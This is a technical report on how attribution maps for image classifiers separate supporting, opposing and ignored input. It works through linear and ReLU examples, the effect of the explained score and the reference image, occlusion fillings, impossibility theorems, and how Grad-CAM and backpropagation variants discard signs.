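# Supporting, Opposing and Ignored Input in Attribution Maps of Image Classifiers

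## Evidence for a class, evidence against it, and input the model ignores

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "cat". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training on many labelled pictures. The network receives the picture as a list of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. It outputs one raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. A last step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With a dog logit of 4, a cat logit of 1 and no other classes, the dog gets a probability of about 95%.

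Such a network can have millions of weights, and nobody can tell from them why it classified a particular picture as a dog. An attribution map is one attempt to explain this, giving each pixel or region of the picture a number for its part in one output of the network. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display as a heatmap, with red where the input raises the output and blue where it lowers it. The target class is the class whose score the map explains. It need not be the class the network predicts, so one can ask for the cat map of a picture that the network classifies as a dog. The explained score is normally the logit, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, defines each entry in the map as the signed contribution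 of one input to that score.

A pixel can raise the target score, lower it, or leave it unchanged. Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, called these positive, negative and nuisance factors and designed one method to identify all three. In a test picture of a dog and a cat, their map for "dog" gives positive scores to the dog's pixels, negative scores to the cat's, and nothing to the background.

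### A classifier with three inputs

The three cases are easiest to see in a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a classifier receives only three numbers: *a* for how strongly a snout shows in the picture, *b* for whiskers, and *c* for the brightness of the sky. Its dog logit is

dog logit = 2*a* − *b* + 0*c*

A picture with *a* = 3, *b* = 2 and *c* = 5 has a dog logit of 6 − 2 + 0 = 4. For a linear model like this one, Ruiz and colleagues define the attribution map as each weight times its input. The snout contributes 6, the whiskers −2 and the sky 0, which add up to the logit. Setting the inputs to zero one at a time confirms these contributions. The logit falls to −2 without the snout, rises to 6 without the whiskers and stays at 4 without the sky. Ancona and colleagues proved that all five of the methods they compared give the same map for a linear model.

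A map of the weights alone would be different, with entries 2, −1 and 0. The weights measure how the logit would respond to a small change in each input, while the products measure how much each input contributed to the logit for this picture, and the two can rank the inputs in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues give the example of forecasting capital from two investments as 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The second has the larger weight, but with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000.

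Many maps go through one more step before anyone looks at them, and here the sign can disappear.

| Input | Weight | Value | Contribution | Absolute value | Negatives cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Whiskers | −1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the map shows absolute values, the whiskers look like weaker evidence of the same kind as the snout, and a reader would conclude that they supported the dog class. Setting negative values to zero instead makes them look like the sky, which the model ignored. In both cases, a reader can't tell from the finished map that the whiskers were evidence against the class.

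Both steps are in current use. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) took absolute values and averaged over the colour channels because they wanted a measure of importance not tied to one class. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) separates positive from negative contributions, then displays only the positive ones. Either choice can suit its purpose, as long as nobody later reads the map as if it still showed the signs. The signs do carry information. When Ancona and colleagues blacked out the negatively scored pixels of a handwritten digit, the network's score for the target digit rose, just as the dog logit rises when the whiskers are removed.

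### Why a ReLU network is linear within a region

A very common kind of neural network is linear in pieces, though not as a whole. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias to each sum, and passes the result through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Ruiz and colleagues treat the ReLUs as switches. For a given picture, each ReLU is either on, and passes its sum along unchanged, or off, and passes along zero. With the switches fixed and biases left aside, the network is a series of matrix multiplications, which can be combined into a single matrix. So for that picture, the whole network reduces to one weight per input number.

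A small enough change to the picture flips no switches, so the same weights apply throughout a region around it. The exceptions are rare pictures that sit exactly on a border between regions. Crossing a border flips at least one switch and changes the weights. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise linear, or piecewise affine when it includes constants. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) notes that deep ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous piecewise affine functions.

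Two ReLU units are enough to show it. Let

dog logit = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*a*)

At *a* = 3 and *b* = 2 both units are on, and the logit is (*a* − *b*) + *a* = 2*a* − *b*, as in the linear example. At *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 the first unit is off, and the logit is *a*. The whiskers therefore count against the dog in the first picture, while in the second, small changes to them don't affect the logit.

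The gradient is the list of derivatives of the logit, one for each input number, and inside a region it is just the list of weights in force there. Multiplying each pixel by its derivative gives the map known as gradient times input. For the two pictures above it gives 6, −2, 0 and 2, 0, 0, which add up to the logits 4 and 2. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that this works for every ReLU network without biases. Multiplying all the pixels by the same positive number *k* flips no switches, so it multiplies the logit by *k* as well: *f*(*kx*) = *k f*(*x*). Differentiating both sides with respect to *k*, at *k* = 1, gives

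∇*f*(*x*) · *x* = *f*(*x*)

Most real networks have biases, and then the sum needs a second term, the gradient with respect to each bias times that bias:

*f*(*x*) = ∇ₓ*f* · *x* + ∇_b *f* · *b*

If the second unit in the example were ReLU(*a* − 1), the first picture would have a logit of 3. The inputs would still contribute 6, −2 and 0, and the bias would contribute the remaining −1.

This remainder can be large. Srinivas and Fleuret count the stored averages of batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the network, as implicit biases, and observe that these are often much larger than the explicit ones. The remainder can even be the whole output. Their example is *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) at *x* = 2, where the output is 1, the gradient is 0, and the input gets no credit. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, writes the full account as one matrix per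 picture, with a row for each class, a column for each input number and a last column for the biases. Each row sums exactly to that class's logit.

An input's entry can differ from the effect of removing that input, even when the entries add up to the exact total. In the two-unit network, the snout input *a* contributes 6, but setting it to zero lowers the logit by only 4, because both units become inactive as *a* decreases. This difference matters a good deal in large networks. In Inception V3, which classifies photographs, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an input's effect.

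A score of zero needs some care too. The sky scores zero because its weight is zero, but a black pixel, with value zero, also scores zero whatever its weight, and the network might well respond if that pixel lit up. (The absence of something can itself be evidence, which gradient times input has no way to record at such a pixel.)

The identity also depends on the architecture. Vision transformers, which *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes as a dominant design, cut the picture into patches and mix them using weights computed from the picture itself. Their gradient therefore has two parts. The first is the effect of changing the input while the weights stay fixed, and the second comes from how the weights change with the input. For example, *f*(*x*) = *x* · *x* can be read as an input *x* multiplied by a weight *x*. At *x* = 3 the output is 9 and the gradient is 6, so gradient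 times input is 18, twice the output. *DAVE* drops the second part of the gradient, which in this example leaves a gradient of 3 and brings the product back to 9.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) goes further and says that gradient methods "conserve nothing", meaning that their scores do not have to add up to the prediction. That is fair for plain gradient times input on a transformer, but too strong for ReLU networks, where the scores add up exactly to the prediction once the bias terms are included.

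### Whether the model uses the input and whether the input is informative

The explanation so far doesn't depend on any fact about dogs. The sky scores zero because this model gives it no weight. Finding out whether the sky is related to dogs would require looking at the data.

A model uses a piece of input if changing that piece, with the rest of the picture held fixed, changes the output. An input is informative if it is statistically dependent on the true class. Clark and colleagues illustrated the difference with equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, some of which they overlaid with the same translucent watermark. In one version, the watermark covered 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so four in five watermarked pictures showed dogs. In another, it covered half of each and was uninformative. The watermark's pixels are the same in both versions, so nobody can tell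 from a single picture whether the watermark is informative.

The two questions have independent answers, which makes four combinations:

| | Informative about the class | Uninformative about the class |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses it** | A watermark found mostly on dogs, in a classifier that has come to rely on it | Lighting, in a classifier that corrects for it |
| **Model ignores it** | The object's appearance, where it can change without moving the logits | Sky that is equally common behind cats and dogs and has no weight |

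The snout and the watermark both belong in the top left cell. An input can be used and informative without being a sound basis for a decision. Clark and colleagues trained networks on pictures with the uneven watermark. On pictures of the same kind, these networks ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time. The figure fell to 79% when the watermark was spread evenly, so the networks had relied on it.

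A model is often right to use an uninformative input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives lighting, weather and objects in front of the animal as possible examples, and *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) also mentions background lighting. None of these distinguishes a dog from a cat, but a model that measures the light can correct for its effect on how the fur looks. Such an input is usually called a suppressor.

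Suppressors also make it less clear what it means for a model to "use" an input. Haufe and colleagues show that the best model can give an input a weight specifically to make its output independent of that input, and they doubt that "using a feature" means much here. The definition above counts the input as used, because changing it alone would affect the output. This seems more practical, since a gradient also measures that effect.

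The most surprising example is in the bottom left cell. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that they could run backwards and trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its last layer holds the 1,000 logits and a large set of other numbers that play no part in the classification. They combined the logits from one photograph with the other numbers from a second, and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph but had all 1,000 logits of the first. A similar attack on ResNet-152, an ordinary network, came close to the same result. So the content of a picture can change completely to a human eye without changing the classifier's output. The network ignores a coordinated change across the whole image. No single pixel need have a weight of zero for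 this to happen, so an attribution map would not necessarily show a blank patch.

Accuracy alone does not always show whether a network ignores an uninformative feature or detects it and subtracts it. The networks that Clark and colleagues trained on the evenly spread watermark scored about 89% on test pictures whether the watermarks were unevenly spread, evenly spread or absent. Either kind of network would produce this result.

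### The word "nuisance"

Researchers have used "nuisance" for inputs in all four cells. Ruiz and colleagues use it for information with no effect on the output, which covers the whole bottom row, though they also call the same pixels "non-discriminative", which suggests something about the class. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) defines a nuisance as anything that affects the picture but is uninformative for the task, whether or not a model uses it. Haufe and colleagues use "nuisance term" for an uninformative input that the best model subtracts (top right). Jacobsen and colleagues use "nuisance variables" for the numbers their classifier leaves out, which turn out to carry information about the class (bottom left).

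*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) supplies the remaining part, the top left. The nuisance is the background in pictures of cows and penguins. Cows mostly stand on grass and penguins near snow, so the background predicts the animal. Models exploit this correlation, which fails when a cow is photographed somewhere else.

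A word with that many meanings is little help in reading a map, so the rest of this report uses narrower terms. Supporting evidence is input that raises the explained score relative to a stated reference, and opposing evidence is input that lowers it. In the snout example, the reference is zero for all three inputs. Ignored input is input whose variation does not change the model's output. Uninformative input is statistically independent of the true class, whether or not the model uses it. A suppressor is uninformative input that a model uses to cancel noise in informative input. "Nuisance term" refers only to the part of the output left over in disentangled masked backpropagation (the method of Ruiz and colleagues) after the positive and negative parts have been taken out.

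## How the explained score and the reference image decide the sign

Whether a pixel is evidence for or against a class depends on two choices, the score that the pixel is supposed to raise or lower and the reference image to compare the picture with. Both were easy to overlook in the linear dog classifier, because the score was the dog logit and the reference was zero for every input. Changing either one can turn supporting evidence into opposing evidence, even if the network and the picture stay the same.

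### One feature and three logits

Suppose a classifier has the classes dog, cat and car. Its logits for a picture are 3, 1 and 0 with no fur visible, and 4, 3 and 0 with the fur visible. The fur raises the dog logit by 1 and the cat logit by 2.

| Score | Without fur | With fur | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Dog logit minus car logit | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Dog logit minus the mean of the other two | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
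| Dog logit minus cat logit | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Log-odds of dog | 1.69 | 0.95 | −0.74 |
| Probability of dog | 0.84 | 0.72 | −0.12 |

(The log-odds are the logarithm of the dog's probability divided by the probability of everything else.)

All six rows are correct. The fur raises the dog logit, but it raises the cat logit more, and because softmax probabilities sum to one, the dog's probability falls. The fur helps the network tell a dog from a car but makes it harder to tell a dog from a cat, so whether it is evidence for a dog depends on which class the dog is compared with.

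Whether an input appears to be ignored also depends on which score is explained. Whiskers that raise only the cat logit have no effect on the dog logit, but they lower the dog probability. A feature that raises all three logits by 1 looks like supporting evidence in all three logit maps but changes none of the probabilities.

### Why softmax ignores a common shift

That last case is general. Adding the same number *t* to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels:

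e^(*z*_c + *t*) / Σ e^(*z*_i + *t*) = e^*t* e^(*z*_c) / (e^*t* Σ e^(*z*_i)) = e^(*z*_c) / Σ e^(*z*_i)

The shift can differ from picture to picture. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function *g*(*x*) to every logit of a network. This leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged but adds the gradient of *g* to the gradient of each logit. They conclude that the gradient of one logit is meaningless on its own. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a specific alteration of this kind, which makes the logits depend strongly on the units at a single position of the network's last pooling layer without changing the probabilities.

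Changing a classifier's weights can flip signs in a class activation map (CAM) even when its predictions stay the same. A CAM is a weighted sum of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show where the network's last convolutional layer has detected various patterns. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) adds a constant δ to the weights that connect one feature map to all of the classes. Every logit moves by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change, but the CAM changes by δ times the feature map at every location. If δ is negative and large enough, a region that the CAM marked as supporting the class is now marked as opposing it.

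It is less clear how much this matters for networks that nobody has tampered with, but there is a reason to expect the common shift to be small. Lerma and Lucas (2023) show in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that the slope of the usual training loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. These slopes add up to zero over all classes. A plain gradient step that strengthens a feature's connection to some classes therefore weakens its connection to others by the same total, so training does not push the network towards a common shift.

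Measurements by Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) in *DiffGradCAM* fit this. They modified Grad-CAM, a version of CAM that gets its weights from the gradient of a logit, by replacing the logit with the target logit minus the mean of all the others. On four ordinary ImageNet networks, the resulting mean-margin maps differed from the Grad-CAM maps by a mean squared error below 0.001, with both scaled from 0 to 1. They then fine-tuned the networks to draw Grad-CAM towards the edges of the picture. In ResNet-50, this changed the Grad-CAM maps by 0.232 on average and the mean-margin maps by only 0.057. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network, the two changed about equally (0.111 and 0.115).

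So the shift looks more like a way to deliberately disguise a model than a common cause of wrong signs. But the dog logit may still be a poor guide to the choice between dog and cat, because with 1,000 classes, a feature can raise the logits of every furry animal and barely change the mean logit.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that e to the power of the dog logit can be read as the unnormalised probability of seeing this picture among pictures of dogs. When they trained networks to make this implicit model of pictures more accurate, the gradient maps improved. On this reading, the dog logit partly measures how typical the picture is of dog pictures. It is reasonable to explain that typicality, and fur would count in the picture's favour.

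### Logits, probabilities and margins

The case for explaining probabilities is that they are what the network was trained to get right. Lerma and Lucas point out that, for a correctly classified picture, the training loss depends only on the probability of the true class. The gradient of that probability also shows how the other classes come in:

∂*p*_c/∂*x* = *p*_c (∂*z*_c/∂*x* − Σ *p*_i ∂*z*_i/∂*x*)

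The bracket is the slope of the target logit minus the probability-weighted average slope of all logits. If the fur appears gradually, the slopes are 1, 2 and 0. At the start, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the weighted average is 1.07 and the dog's probability is already falling. A shift common to all logits adds the same amount to both terms and cancels.

The main drawback is that this gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence increases. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest logits for methods such as Grad-CAM, which use the gradient at one point, and probabilities for methods that sum gradients between two images.

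Contrasting the target with its rivals directly avoids the shrinking. In *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang proposed subtracting from the target's map a weighted average of the maps of all other classes:

contrast = φ_target − Σ α_s φ_s

Here φ is a map of one logit, and α_s is the probability of class *s* computed without the target. For the fur, the weights are 0.73 for cat and 0.27 for car, so the contrast is 1 − (0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 0) = −0.46. For gradients, this contrast is the slope of the log-odds. Multiplying it by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the target's probability, gives the slope of the probability. The two slopes always have the same sign because *p*(1 − *p*) is positive. *DiffGradCAM* defines one of its margins as the target's logit minus the logarithm of the average of the rivals' exponentiated logits. This margin equals the log-odds plus a constant.

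In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiments with their own code. They trained a VGG-16 network to recognise 200 species of birds and chose pictures for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. They then kept only the parts of each picture with positive scores in a Grad-CAM map, or only those with negative scores, and blurred the rest. The figures are the average probability of a species when only the two most likely species are considered.

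| Species explained | Whole picture | Positive parts, logit map | Positive parts, contrast map | Negative parts, logit map | Negative parts, contrast map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Second most likely | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The 0.40 in the bottom row is the most informative entry. The logit map marks those parts of the picture as evidence against the second species, but keeping only them raised that species' share from 0.29 to 0.40. Some of the rise may come from the blur, since removing most of a picture's detail could move any close result towards an even split. However, the contrast map was tested with the same blur, and keeping only its negative parts lowered the share to 0.20.

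Eriksson and colleagues add that the contrast map's better result is unsurprising, because it explains the same probability that the experiment measures. They also found that the advantage mostly disappears when one class dominates. For pictures whose second most likely species had a probability below 10%, keeping the positive parts left the top species at a probability of 0.98 with either map. Keeping the negative parts still gave different results, 0.44 with the logit map and 0.35 with the contrast map.

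An average over rivals, weighted or not, still merges the cat with the car. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) instead make one map per rival, called a ContrastiveCAM. They start from HiResCAM, a class activation map whose entries add up to the logit if the last layer is linear and has no bias. Subtracting the cat map from the dog map then gives entries that add up to the dog-cat margin, and anything common to both maps cancels. The full set of margins also determines the probability. For the fur-free picture, the dog's logit is 2 above the cat's and 3 above the car's, so the dog's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻² + e⁻³) = 0.84.

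Setpal and Liu used these margin maps to train networks to rely less on the background. Accuracy rose from 42% to 73% on bird photographs that paired water birds with land and land birds with water, but by only about one percentage point on ImageNet pictures with replaced backgrounds. This is good evidence that the maps are useful for training, but weaker evidence about the maps themselves, because the comparison with other training methods also changed the loss function.

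*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) splits a margin into a target effect and a foil effect. The fur would have a target effect of +1 and a foil effect of −2, for a total of −1. The method gives a signed share of the margin to each concept, a recurring direction in a network's internal activity that an algorithm extracts from pictures of a class. One concept that the paper's ResNet-50 associated with beagles had a strongly negative score for beagle against English foxhound. Several others raised both logits, so most of their effect cancelled. More of the same concepts favoured the beagle when the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network confuses with beagles less often.

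Visser and colleagues then tested 202 pairs of classes by deleting the two top-ranked concepts. This moved the margin in the predicted direction more than deleting random concepts or those chosen by the usual single-class ranking. The advantage over the single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival.

Oh and Noh instead drop softmax from the explanation. They attach a second output layer to the network, train it to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and draw the map from that layer. The original layer still makes the network's prediction, so the map explains a different classifier from the one in use. Their results are mixed. They measured how much the network's confidence dropped when they multiplied the image by its map. On photographs of cars, the new layer reduced this drop from 49% to 4% for CAM on ResNet-50 but increased it from 31% to 44% for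 CAM on VGG-16. They also set negative weights to zero before drawing the map, which discards the opposing evidence whose sign the new layer was meant to restore.

The best score depends on the purpose. A single logit is a fair choice for finding everything dog-like in a picture. To explain why the network preferred one answer, a margin or the log-odds seems safer, because an equal change in all the logits can't produce the sign. Either way, the map's label needs to name the score.

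### Occlusion, integrated gradients and a bump

The other choice is the reference input. Its role is plainest in occlusion, which replaces one region of the picture with a fixed filling, such as grey or black, and records how far the score falls:

contribution = *f*(picture) − *f*(picture with the region replaced)

A positive contribution means that the score is higher with the real content than with the filling. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, changes the whole picture at once. It starts at a reference picture *x*′, often plain black, and moves in a straight line to the actual picture *x*, averaging each pixel's derivative along the way. The pixel's contribution is that average times the pixel's total change:

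contribution of pixel *j* = (*x*_j − *x*′_j) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*_j (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

The contributions of all pixels add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). With only one input, occlusion and integrated gradients both reduce to this difference, which makes it easy to see what the reference does. Take a score that depends on a single brightness value:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 1)

The score rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then falls steadily, passing 0 at *x* = 2 and −1 at *x* = 3. Suppose the actual brightness is 2.

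| Reference | Score at the reference | Score at 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Gradient times input gives a fourth answer, −2, because the input is 2 and the slope there is −1. The bias inside the second ReLU accounts for the remaining +2.

The entries of −1 and +1 are consistent because a brightness of 2 gives a lower score than the reference value of 1 and a higher score than the reference value of 3. In both cases the slope between the two points is −1, so making the pixel brighter would lower the score, even where the pixel counts as supporting evidence.

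A pixel can have a contribution of zero even when the model uses it. As this pixel's brightness rises from 0 to 2, the score goes up by 1 and then down by 1, so the pixel's contribution relative to 0 is zero. Any small change in its brightness from 2 would still change the score.

Occlusion can also give a misleading zero when one input can substitute for another. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) gives the example max(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) with the inputs 1, 1 and 0. Setting any one of them to zero leaves the maximum at 1, so occlusion gives all three a contribution of zero, including the two that support the score. Similarly, when Gu and Tresp removed one zebra's head from a photograph of two zebras, the probability of "zebra" fell only from 0.9999 to 0.9995 in VGG-16 and was unchanged to four decimal places in Inception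 V3. Using logits instead of probabilities did not always help.

One remedy is to keep one input, remove all the others, and share the resulting drop in score equally among them. In the example, this gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. It works because the score drops only when both supporting inputs are removed.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

One might hope that the bump is a contrived case and that signs are usually a fair guide to what would happen if a pixel changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the sign alone cannot justify this hope for a large family of methods. Their theorems cover every method with two properties:

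- **Completeness:** the contributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the contribution that its own function would give it.

Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a widely used method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

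The theorems also need two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the reference must at least sometimes lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. A black reference usually lies outside that range if the user wants to know what happens when a grey pixel gets slightly brighter. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to behave in any given way near the actual value and follow different straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

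Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the actual input and any contribution, there is a model that has both. For example, near *x* = 2, the bump *f* falls as brightness rises, while −*f* rises, yet both have a contribution of zero relative to 0. In one dimension, the contribution depends only on the function's values at the reference and the actual input, so bending the function between these points, or far away at the reference, can produce any combination of local behaviour and contribution.

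Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence in terms of a test. Suppose someone looks only at an input's contribution and has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the score rises with this input" and "the score falls with it". The test's specificity is the chance of accepting the first when it is true, and its sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

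specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which a coin toss achieves as well. A positive contribution does not in general mean that increasing the input would increase the score, and a zero does not mean that the score is insensitive to it.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may not be worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. First, they show that for a simple family of curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn from a bell curve, the sign of the contribution at *x* = 1 differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time, for a suitable reference. Second, they trained ten networks on each of three collections of small pictures and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at predicting whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, and the plain gradient did no better. Single pixels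 are a hard test because each has so little effect, and the experiment does not show how well the signs of larger regions would predict changes in the output.

Despite the theorems, a complete map still correctly accounts for the change in score from the reference to the picture. For linear models, the methods in the comparison recover the model's behaviour exactly. For a small enough change, the gradient reliably shows whether the score is sensitive to an input. To find out what a particular change would do, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making it and running the model again. This can require a lot of computation. In their example of ten pixels that might contain a watermark, guaranteeing a 90% chance of detecting a dependence takes about 20,000 runs.

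### When the filling is itself evidence

Methods that run the model on a changed picture must fill the removed part with something, because no pixel value means "empty". Dabkowski and Gal (2017) note in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* that a green filling can suggest grass, which can raise the score of animals often seen on it, such as giraffes. Suppose a patch of sky has no effect on the giraffe logit, but covering it with green raises that logit from 2 to 2.5. Occlusion then gives the sky a contribution of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the map shows it as evidence against a giraffe.

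Less colourful fillings have the same problem. In an example from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), ResNet-50 classified a partly masked photograph of a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. It misclassified the photograph whether the masks covered the most important regions, the least important ones or random ones, so the pattern of masks seems to have mattered more than which regions they hid.

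A filling that consistently favours one class can give a whole map the wrong sign. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied a network that detects tumours in brain scans. Blacking out irrelevant parts of a scan changed its prediction from "tumour" to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible, and the shift towards "healthy" persisted when they spared the central patches where tumours were most likely to be. An occlusion map for "tumour" would then show irrelevant tissue as supporting evidence, because covering it lowers the score.

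Every obvious replacement has some drawback. Blurring avoids hard edges, but Dabkowski and Gal observe that it removes little from a seashore or a mountain, which is already mostly smooth. They alternated at random between a blurred copy and a random colour with added noise, so that no single replacement could dominate. Prediction difference analysis averages the model's output over many plausible contents for the missing region. The contribution then compares the actual content with what usually appears in such surroundings. This reference differs from black and can give a different sign. Integrated gradients also depends on its reference. If the reference is black, the method passes through a series of darkened pictures and, like gradient times input, always gives a black pixel zero.

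Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's output instead of changing the filling. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on clean pictures. Then they fit a small linear adjustment to the logits so that predictions on masked pictures match those on the clean originals as closely as possible. On the brain scans, this improved how SHAP and LIME (a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for many masked copies) ranked the parts of the picture. One drawback is that the training target stays "tumour" even when the mask covers the tumour. The resulting map also describes the corrected network, so a sign in it need not hold for the original network.

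## How common methods lose the sign or mix the factors

A method's arithmetic can remove the sign even when the score and reference are fixed. Some methods drop the sign in a last step before display, where it is easy to recover. Others drop it at every layer from the logit back to the pixels, which can also erase the differences between the maps for different classes.

### Absolute values and colour channels

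Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed an early gradient map for deep image classifiers. The entry for the pixel in row *i* and column *j* is

*M*_ij = max_c |∂*S*/∂*x*_ijc|

where *S* is the class score and *c* runs over the three colours. Three signed derivatives enter for each pixel and one non-negative number leaves, so supporting and opposing evidence merge. Ancona and colleagues left this map out of their comparison for that reason.

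Simonyan and colleagues wanted to find the pixels that need the smallest change to affect the score the most, so the direction of the change didn't matter. The sign of a plain derivative also doesn't reliably show whether a pixel supports the class, since a pixel can support the class relative to its reference and still have a negative slope, as in the brightness example. Taking absolute values loses more information with gradient times input, because there the sign is that of the pixel's contribution.

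Combining the colours can lose information even without absolute values. Suppose the red, green and blue values of one pixel contribute 3, −3 and 0 to the dog logit. Their sum, 0, is the pixel's correct total, but it makes the pixel look ignored, even though changing the red value alone would change the logit. Adding the absolute values instead gives 6, which makes the pixel visible again but loses the sign. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) describes this as the usual practice for gradient maps. Only three separate maps, one per colour, avoid both problems.

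### The final ReLU in Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, the class activation map with weights taken from gradients, ends by removing the negative part of its weighted sum. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, define it in two steps:

α_k = (1/*Z*) Σ_ij ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏ_ij

map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k *A*ᵏ)

Here *y* is the logit, *A*ᵏ is the *k*-th feature map and *Z* is the number of positions in it. Each weight α_k is the average slope of the logit with respect to one feature map. Suppose a fur map has weight 1 and a whisker map has weight −2.

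| Position | Fur | Whiskers | Weighted sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Cat's face | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Where the animals overlap | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At each position, the ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so opposing evidence (the cat's face) looks the same as ignored input (the sky). Where the two feature maps overlap, they had already cancelled to zero in the sum, just as the colours did.

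Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they were interested only in features that raise the score, and because negative positions probably belong to other classes. They also reverse the sign of the gradients before the same two steps to produce a "counterfactual" map, which marks the regions whose removal should raise the score. Subtracting this map from the ordinary one, before any rescaling, restores the signed sum, because ReLU(*s*) − ReLU(−*s*) = *s*.

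If the weighted sum is negative everywhere, every position counted against the class, but the ordinary map is blank and the network appears to have ignored the whole picture. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) describes such failures for a few samples.

### The backward ReLU in DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

Software computes a gradient by starting at the logit and passing a signal back through the network, one layer at a time. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation change what happens to this signal at each ReLU. Let *z* be the number that entered the ReLU when the network processed the picture, *R* the signal arriving from the logit's side, and *R*′ the signal that continues towards the pixels. In this notation, the rules that *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets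 side by side are:

- **Gradient:** *R*′ = *R* if *z* > 0, otherwise 0
- **DeconvNet:** *R*′ = ReLU(*R*)
- **Guided backpropagation:** *R*′ = ReLU(*R*) if *z* > 0, otherwise 0

| Unit | Arriving signal | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Active | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Inactive | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

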